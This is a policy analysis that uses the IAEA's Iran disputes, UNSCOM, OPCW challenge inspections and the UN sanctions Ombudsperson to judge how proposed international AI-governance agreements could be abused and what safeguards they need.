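On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported to its Board of Governors on undeclared nuclear work at several sites in Iran. The Board, which consists of member states, found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

Iran had objected to the report before the attacks. In IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the agency circulated to all members at Iran's request, Iran complained that Grossi's assessment relied on material from Israel and reopened questions that the Board had closed in 2015. Iran also accused the United States, Britain, France and Germany of abusing the Board's mandate.

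The charges became more serious after the bombing started. An adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament alleged that Grossi had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists (Shafaq News, *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel*, 2025). A senior lawmaker claimed that guards kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes (Iran International, *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges*, 2025). In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, called Grossi "one of our enemies" and accused him of passing information to Iran's other enemies. The agency did not immediately respond (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026).

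Grossi had already answered similar charges in 2025. In June he told reporters that his warnings about Iran "could never be conceived as a justification" for war (Stickings, 2025). In November he said that claims that his agency had supplied information for Israel's attacks were "lies", and that the sites were already publicly known (The Jerusalem Post, 2025).

The accusations differ a good deal in strength.

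- Leaked reports. Confidential reports do reach the press early. Grossi said in Tehran that this frustrated him, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Frustrated at Iran Reports Being Leaked* (2023). Iran's foreign ministry blames American and European pressure, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). But the reports go to member governments, any of which could be the source, and the agency itself declassified its report of 4 June 2026 six days later.
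- Locations. Iran's mission in Vienna protested when Grossi spoke publicly about where its nuclear material was, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. The June 2026 report, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), also describes vehicles near a tunnel at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The Board had asked Grossi to include locations, so here the staff were following the members' instructions.
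- Political use of the Board. In RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, published by a British defence think tank, the analyst Darya Dolzikova accepts that this charge may hold some water. The four governments Iran named had proposed the resolution, and the vote was not unanimous. She finds the same charge against the technical staff unconvincing, because they had documented similar concerns under several directors.
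- Spying for Israel. Iran has published no convincing evidence. Information did move in the other direction, since Israel gave the agency much of the nuclear archive that its agents took from Iran in 2018. Israel also cited its own intelligence when it attacked.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iranian authorities had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

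Grossi's denial is probably sincere, but UNSCOM's chief also denied knowing about the hidden antennas, and he may have been telling the truth. The head of an agency cannot rule out that a government has recruited one of its technicians. An outside investigator could look into such a charge, but none has examined Iran's.

Iran has one protection that it can use alone, the right to reject individual inspectors. It rejected several from European states after their governments backed a resolution against it. The agency still had 125 inspectors in its Iran office, but complained that losing experienced people made its work harder. A country can therefore use this right to keep out spies, but also to obstruct honest inspectors.

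In July 2025 Iran suspended all cooperation with the UN nuclear agency. By June 2026 the agency had access to only one of Iran's declared sites, the Bushehr power station, and could not determine where an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% was. Iran says its main reason is the danger of further attack. In November 2026 it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats, and asked that nobody disclose or exploit information about its programme, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The United States had just offered up to $20 million for such information.

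Dolzikova warns that other countries may conclude that openness helps their enemies choose targets. An AI agreement on MIRI's November model would make this worry more reasonable. The IAEA cannot attack anyone, but under that model the two governments that received the CTB's information could also carry out Protective Actions.

### Long periods of ordinary inspection

These disputes are a small part of what inspectors do. In 2024 the IAEA made 682 inspections in a group of 32 states, 493 of them in Iran, according to figures Iran quoted in its own defence. The OPCW has inspected chemical plants and weapons stores for almost 30 years and watched its members destroy every stockpile they declared. Neither body has a known history of extorting companies or closing lawful plants.

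Good conduct may explain part of this record, but both agencies also have limited powers. The IAEA can report a violation, and its Board can refer the case to the Security Council, but its inspectors cannot shut down a reactor. An AI agency that could pause a training run or disable chips would have far more power to misuse.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's best-known failure was doing too little. In the 1980s it inspected Iraq's declared sites but did not discover the full extent of the country's nuclear programme, including its work on weapons. In MIRI's view, an AI agency that repeated this mistake would be worse than one that occasionally spied.

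The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access and that each state can accept or refuse. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021. The agency can complain that without the protocol it cannot rule out secret nuclear work in Iran, but it cannot force Iran to accept the protocol. Under MIRI's November draft, by contrast, the United States and China could impose wider inspections on everyone.

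The agency's staff have also stood up to a powerful member. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, reported that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. This contradicted part of the American case for war, but the United States still invaded.

### Two theories of misconduct

Political scientists usually explain misconduct by international organisations in one of two ways. The first, principal–agent theory, comes from the economics of employment. Member states hand a task to staff who know more about the daily work than the states do, and who may have their own aims, such as larger budgets or easier work. Staff can pursue those aims until the states notice. States can reduce the problem by choosing staff carefully, demanding reports, withholding money and dismissing people. MIRI's drafts rely heavily on such remedies.

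Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore gave a different explanation in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999). They drew on the sociologist Max Weber's argument that bureaucracies gain authority from impersonal rules and expertise, and argued that the same rules and expertise can lead loyal officials to do harm. Officials may start to value a procedure more than its purpose, or apply one method to countries that have little in common. They may tolerate exceptions until these become routine. If they hear little criticism from outside the organisation, they may not notice its mistakes. Departments with different values may also pursue conflicting goals.

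An AI agency could easily develop such habits. If the Director-General reissued an emergency limit every 30 days for five years, new employees would probably see this as the normal way to set limits. Tighter supervision might not help, because the supervisors could be used to it too.

Both theories explain part of what happened in Iraq. Before 1991 the IAEA concentrated on material that Iraq had declared, so its staff could follow procedure perfectly and still miss the weapons programme. UNSCOM's inspectors borrowed scanners to solve an unusually hard problem and came to depend on them. If Ritter was right, the inspectors also lost control of the results.

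Neither theory in its simplest form accounts for the country that benefited. Some people inside UNSCOM also worked for one member's intelligence services, so the members had not jointly lost control of their staff. Principal–agent theory can cover this if one treats each member as a separate employer that can give some of the staff private instructions. The panel's remedy was to use UN employees. The November draft would instead have American and Chinese inspectors approve training runs, so many of the people doing the most sensitive work would have a second employer from the start.

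### Powerful members or agency staff

In Iraq and at the OPCW, a powerful member had the motive for abuse. Staff sometimes took the initiative, as when Ritter sought Israeli help and UNSCOM asked the United States for equipment. But the inspectors wanted to find weapons, and it was Washington that put the recordings to wider use. Iran's best-supported complaint also concerns member states, which control the Board. The table shows how MIRI's two drafts would treat similar conduct by an AI agency or its members.

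| Conduct | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| A leading power hides listening equipment in the inspectors' kit | A council majority could find it in violation; it has one vote of 15 | The United States or China could block the finding |
| A leading power uses information from inspections for its own purposes | ISIA may not share details of a declared run unless it finds a violation | The CTB must share everything with both powers; no rule limits later use |
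| One power campaigns to remove the Director-General | Needs two-thirds of the council | Fails unless the other power agrees |
| An official sells inspection data to a country's enemy | Breaches confidentiality; no stated penalty for the official | The same |

The November draft protects against abuse by one power acting alone better than critics usually acknowledge. China would receive the same information as the United States and would have strong reason to look for hidden antennas.

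That protection depends on China wanting to use it, and China might keep quiet about American spying on a Brazilian laboratory in return for a similar favour elsewhere. Powerful members were the main source of abuse in both of the clearer cases, and the drafts restrain them least.

### How likely abuse would be

Counting years gives a crude estimate. By late 2026 the IAEA had existed for 69 years and the OPCW for 29, and UNSCOM lasted about 8. That makes 106 years, with two serious abuses if the eavesdropping counts as one and Bustani's removal as the other. If abuses happen at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

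1 − e^(−*rt*)

With *r* = 2/106 and *t* = 15, roughly how long Bourgon expects MIRI's agreement to last, the chance of a serious abuse is about 25%. If *r* is based only on UNSCOM's record of one abuse in 8 years, the chance is about 85%.

An AI agency would probably be closer to UNSCOM than to the average. UNSCOM relied on national intelligence services, searched for what a government was hiding, and gave powerful members access to secrets they wanted. An agency built on the November draft would share all three features. It seems more likely than not that somebody would seriously misuse it within 15 years.

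Two abuses are far too few to give a precise rate, and the count includes only what became public. The eavesdropping might still be secret if Annan's office had not leaked it. The rate also depends on which bodies are counted. Counting only inspectors leaves out other uses of international power, such as the UN terrorist sanctions list, while adding peaceful technical agencies would lower the rate.

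A dishonest official would also have more to gain from AI than from uranium or nerve gas. A nuclear inspector can steal secrets about reactors and perhaps weapons, while an AI inspector might see code that is useful to banks, drug companies and armies. None of these international bodies has had power over a technology with so many uses. But American and Chinese officials would watch each other far more closely than most governments watch the IAEA.

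Even a high chance of abuse need not rule out an agreement if the abuse is mild. On the earlier illustrative figures, with an 85% chance of abuse, the agreement would still be worth having if the abuse did less than about 9% as much harm as extinction. Bugged radios and a wrongful dismissal did far less harm than that. The loss of trust could be more dangerous if it ended inspections. Iraq went almost four years without inspectors after December 1998, and the clusters that MIRI worries about could complete a banned training run in days.

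## Whether safeguards weaken enforcement and whether they can be added later

The blueprints leave much to later negotiation, and their defenders could also argue that strong safeguards would help those who cheat. Chemical weapons inspections and UN terrorism sanctions provide some evidence on both points. Both systems let governments act quickly on secret intelligence, though neither deals with a danger that could become irreversible within days.

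### An inspection that only a large majority can stop

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its most important rule, which is that an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it (Article IX).

1. Any member state may request an inspection of any place on another member's territory. It sends the request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the council and the Director-General at the same time.
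2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and begins preparations. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.
3. The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. This takes three-quarters of all its members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and preparations continue during the debate.
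4. The accused state must let the inspectors establish the relevant facts, but it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
5. Afterwards the council considers whether the accused broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right to ask. If there was abuse, the council examines whether the accuser should bear some of the cost.

The council has 41 members, so 31 must vote to stop an inspection. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, any nine of the other 39 can keep the inspection going by not voting to stop it.

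The vote would catch only glaring abuse. In the earlier calculation, each council member had an invented 0.3 probability of supporting an unjustified inspection, and so a 0.7 probability of voting to stop one. If members decide independently, the chance of at least 31 such votes out of 39 is

Σ C(39, *k*) 0.7ᵏ 0.3³⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 31 to *k* = 39 ≈ 13%

The council would therefore let about 87% of unjustified inspections go ahead and would almost never stop a justified one. An innocent state has to rely mainly on its right to protect unrelated secrets and on the review after an inspection.

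Under the November draft, an inspection cannot go ahead until the council reaches consensus. The draft sets no deadline for this, so either member can block inspections of its own sites indefinitely, which no state can do alone under Article IX. The draft caps the number of inspections per year but sets no penalty for an abusive request.

MIRI could restore the Convention's rule without enlarging its council. Blocking an inspection would take three-quarters of the council, which means both of its two members, and neither the accuser nor the accused could vote. The United States and China could then inspect each other whenever either asked, up to the annual cap. Brazil could demand an inspection of an American data centre, and China could not stop it alone. But Kenya would lose some protection, because the United States could order an inspection there without China's consent. Kenya would need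 an independent panel to carry out the later review, since its accuser would hold half the seats on the council.

Not every part of the Chemical Weapons Convention suits AI. Its verification annex requires inspectors to arrive "in the minimum time possible", but the accused state may keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours. In that time, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform nearly four times as many operations as MIRI's training limit allows. The November draft allows 24 hours, which is much safer.

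### Nearly three decades without a request

As of July 2025, more than 28 years after the Convention took effect, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In 2026 governments were still using a milder procedure from the same article, which lets one state ask another for an explanation and requires a reply within ten days. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain sent Russia such a request on 5 March, and Russia responded eight days later, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

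Some states have also asked for explanations about Sudan, after reports that its authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons. The OPCW offered Sudan technical help to investigate, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Sudan sits on the council that is examining its case. It will lose that seat in May 2027, according to Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Until then it has one of 41 votes, and it could not use that vote to stop an inspection of its own territory.

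The penalty for abusive inspection requests probably doesn't cripple enforcement, because the countries with the best intelligence can easily afford one inspection and the voting rule strongly favours the accuser. A cautious government might still hesitate to make a request, since it would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the suspect could claim to be innocent and the accuser might have to pay.

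The threat of inspection did not deter Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. According to The Century Foundation, a joint panel of the OPCW and the UN concluded in 2016 that Syrian government forces had carried out at least three chlorine attacks, though the government denied it.

Fear of retaliation is a more plausible explanation. A government that demands access to a rival's military base can expect a similar demand in return. American officials have accused other members of violations, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the rules at Guantánamo Bay, but neither country has asked for an inspection. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

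Governments have also found easier ways to investigate. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. Its fact-finding mission in Syria began in 2014 under an agreement with the Syrian foreign ministry, so nobody had to force the government to admit inspectors. But a host whose consent is necessary can bargain over where inspectors go.

Retaliation and these easier routes explain the record better than the safeguards do. They also explain why governments avoided challenge inspections even when they seemed sure of their evidence. But the Convention's rule has never been tested under pressure, so its existence shows only that the United States, Russia and China were willing to sign it.

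An episode in 2018 is more worrying for AI. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April, a week after a suspected chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions one of the targets. The three governments could reply that Syria would have obstructed the inspectors, but they had a fast procedure with no veto and bombed instead. This gives some reason to doubt Scher and colleagues' hope that quick rulings will persuade states to wait before taking Protective Actions.

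Ordinary administration can also delay inspectors. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the Convention's 193 members had not named the airports or border crossings that inspectors should use, and 107 had given the OPCW no information about radio frequencies. Twenty had supplied incomplete visa information or none. Inspectors can normally serve at most seven years, which makes it harder to keep experienced people, though the OPCW may now rehire former inspectors.

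Funding is a more serious problem. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid. The OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The November draft would make an AI agency even more vulnerable, since only the two council members would fund it at first. Negotiators could speed up inspections a good deal by settling visas, flights and funding in advance, without taking away anyone's right to complain.

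### Eleven years on a sanctions list

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999 and soon extended them to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida and their associates. A committee of the Council's 15 members kept the list of sanctioned names. Any state could propose a name, and the committee added it if no member objected. Governments around the world then had to freeze the person's money and block their travel.

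The committee held no hearings. People often learned of their listing from a bank or the news, without seeing the evidence. To get off the list, they had to persuade a government to take up their case, and any committee member could block their removal.

In October 2001, the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe. The EU froze those assets two days later, and Kadi sued. In 2005, a lower EU court ruled that it could review a measure required by the Security Council only for breaches of the most basic norms of international law.

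The European Court of Justice reversed that decision in September 2008. It had no authority over the UN list, but it could review the EU regulation that put the list into effect. The judges annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and to a foundation in Sweden, because the EU had not shown them the evidence against them or given them a chance to answer it. The judges accepted that a hearing could come after the freeze, since advance warning would have let people move their money. They also left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

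The EU sent Kadi a summary of the committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won, and the Court of Justice upheld the judgment in July 2013. It ruled that the authorities could withhold evidence from Kadi for security reasons, but they had to satisfy the judges that at least one of the reasons for listing him was well founded. They had produced no evidence for the allegations that he denied.

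The UN committee had already removed Kadi's name in October 2012, after a review by the Ombudsperson, an office the Security Council created in 2009. The United Nations describes the Ombudsperson as independent and impartial, and people and organisations can apply to the office without help from a government.

At first the Ombudsperson could only gather information and report to the committee, where a single member could still block a removal. The Security Council changed the voting rule in 2011. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Under both this rule and the chemical weapons rule, a state that wants to stop the process needs many others to agree, although powerful members can still resist a removal by referring the case.

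By 26 September 2024, the Ombudsperson had accepted 111 petitions, and the committee had decided 102 cases through the full procedure, granting 71 requests and refusing 31 (United Nations, 2024). As a result, it had removed 66 people and 28 organisations. It made at least one more removal in February 2025 (United Nations, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025).

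### Whether review weakened the sanctions

The Ombudsperson considers whether there are good grounds to keep someone on the list today, so the 70% success rate doesn't show how often the original listings were wrong. A petitioner might have supported al-Qaida in 2001 and left it since. People with strong cases are also more likely to apply. Even so, most of these petitioners would probably have stayed on the list much longer under the old procedure.

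There is more evidence that the lack of safeguards weakened the sanctions than that the Ombudsperson weakened them. Before the Ombudsperson existed, a ruling by the European court had put the EU at risk of breaking its obligations to the UN. In January 2010, a month after the Security Council created the office, Britain's Supreme Court struck down part of the British rules, largely because people on the UN list had no effective way to challenge their listing. The Council acknowledged such legal challenges in the resolution that created the office.

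The sanctions have continued since review was introduced. They stay in force while the Ombudsperson considers a case, so a slow review harms the petitioner but does not delay enforcement. In 2015 the Council extended the list to Islamic State, and in 2024 the list still contained roughly 250 people and 90 organisations. Nobody seems to have measured whether banks and governments complied better after the reform, or how many people supported terrorism after being removed from the list.

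The reform didn't settle the dispute with the courts either. The European judges decided in 2013 that they still had to examine the reasons for a listing themselves, because the Ombudsperson's procedure was not equivalent to review by a court. In 2024, the Ombudsperson was still discussing with member states how to strengthen the office's independence. People on the Council's other sanctions lists cannot use the office.

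An AI agency could follow this order by keeping chips switched off during an appeal. This would work for a company that missed a deadline or a university caught by a lower limit. A judge could also examine secret evidence in private, as the European court expected to do, and give the owner a summary of it.

Mistakes in the owner's favour would be more dangerous, however. If the Ombudsperson wrongly clears someone, one person regains money and the right to travel, whereas a judge who wrongly returned 10,000 chips to a government with a secret training method could cause a catastrophe. Negotiators could reduce this risk by letting judges return large clusters only to monitored facilities, where inspectors could shut them down again.

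An AI tribunal would probably also be busier than the Ombudsperson, who has received about eight petitions a year. If the Director-General halved the cluster limit, thousands of universities and companies might object in the same week, but a single case could settle most of the complaints because they would concern the same decision.

### Whether negotiators can wait

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members have never amended it. An amendment needs the support of a majority of members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member on the IAEA's Board at the time, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Members have adapted the treaty by other means, such as review conferences every five years and the optional protocol that widened inspections from 1997. Scher and colleagues note that governments have never amended the Outer Space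 Treaty either and have negotiated new treaties instead.

Leaving gaps in an AI agreement with that kind of amendment rule would be unwise, because any government that benefited from the lack of a court could prevent the others from creating one.

The November draft is far easier to change, so adding safeguards later is legally realistic. The United States and China could amend it at a single meeting to establish a court, and other countries could at least ask for one at the review conferences.

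The sanctions list shows why adding safeguards later might still take a long time. The Security Council created the Ombudsperson by ordinary resolution, without a treaty amendment, but only ten years after the first sanctions. It took two more years for the Ombudsperson's recommendations to carry much weight. Bourgon expects MIRI's agreement to last about 10 to 20 years, so a reform at that pace would come about halfway through the agreement or near its end.

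The reform also needed outside pressure. Several European governments had campaigned for fairer procedures, and in 2006 the Council created a small office to receive petitions. The 2008 ruling made the problem much harder to ignore, because the Council relied on European authorities to freeze assets in Europe. Britain and France sat on the Council and were bound by the court's rulings, so they had a strong reason to resolve the conflict.

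National courts could also intervene under an AI agreement, because each country would have to pass its own laws against forbidden training and research. A German judge could annul the German law as it applied to one company. But no EU country would sit on the November draft's council at first, so the ruling would not bind the two countries able to change the rules. Those two countries could treat Germany as a violator and call for sanctions.

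Europe would still have some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and the United States and China would want European help to control those machines. Kenya would have more influence before it joined than afterwards, when a Kenyan court's ruling would put little pressure on Washington or Beijing.

A late safeguard can also be temporary. The Security Council has repeatedly extended the Ombudsperson's mandate for limited periods, most recently until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. Under the November draft, the council could abolish a court as easily as it had created it. A court that protected the United States from China would be fairly safe because the United States could veto its abolition, but one that mainly protected Kenya would last only as long as at least one of the two powers wanted to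 keep it.

Negotiators could deal with this by making some articles harder to amend than others. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has an easier procedure for technical changes. An AI agreement could let the council change a chip limit quickly but allow only a large majority of all members to abolish the court or reduce its powers.

They could also attach the expiry date to a power instead of a safeguard. For example, the Director-General's authority to lower the cluster limit might lapse after two years unless an appeals panel was working by then. Doing this with the ban on large training runs would be reckless, because a government that wanted to resume the race could end the ban by delaying the panel.

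Some safeguards can be added later. An AI agency could accept an outside tribunal for its staff after the treaty took effect, as the OPCW did. If the treaty already established a right to compensation, the rules for calculating it could also come later. Postponing a limit on the council is much riskier, because the council would then have to agree to it.

### Safeguards in order of cost

The table starts with the safeguards that interfere least with urgent enforcement. The order is a judgement, because no existing agency has tested all of these measures under a threat like superintelligence.

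| Safeguard | Delay before the agency can act | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting of misconduct inside the agency | None | Some false reports, and possible leaks |
| Outside audit of past decisions | None | Money, and more people with access to secrets |
| Compensation for wrongful closures | None | Money, and officials who become too cautious |
| Published reasons, after the action | None | Violators may learn how the agency found them |
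| Later judicial review, with the measure still in force | None | A judge may wrongly return dangerous hardware |
| A 12-hour vote to stop an inspection, while preparations continue | None | Stops only glaring abuse |
| Court approval before urgent action | Two days, even with a strict deadline | A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 1.7 times MIRI's training limit |
| Vetoes for many states | No limit | A guilty state needs only one friend |

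Protected reporting is at the top because it needs little more than a clause and a secure address outside the agency. UNSCOM's eavesdropping became public through leaks. A protected channel might have exposed it sooner, but only if the person receiving the reports did not work for the government doing the eavesdropping.

Audits cost more, and a government can weaken them by withholding money. If the auditors relied on the same two countries for funding as the CTB, a budget crisis like the OPCW's could follow an unwelcome report. Members could avoid this by paying for audits several years in advance or splitting the cost among more countries.

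The agency would need to take more care when publishing its reasons in AI cases than in cases about frozen bank accounts. It could immediately say which rule it had applied and present the intelligence in a closed hearing. If it had acted because of a dangerous new training method, the public might have to trust the judge for some years.

Court approval is much easier to justify for a decision that isn't urgent, such as banning a field of research permanently.

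Vetoes weaken enforcement more than any other safeguard because they can protect a violator for as long as the holder likes. The November draft includes two vetoes but almost none of the safeguards that would weaken enforcement less, even though most of those would not delay an inspector.
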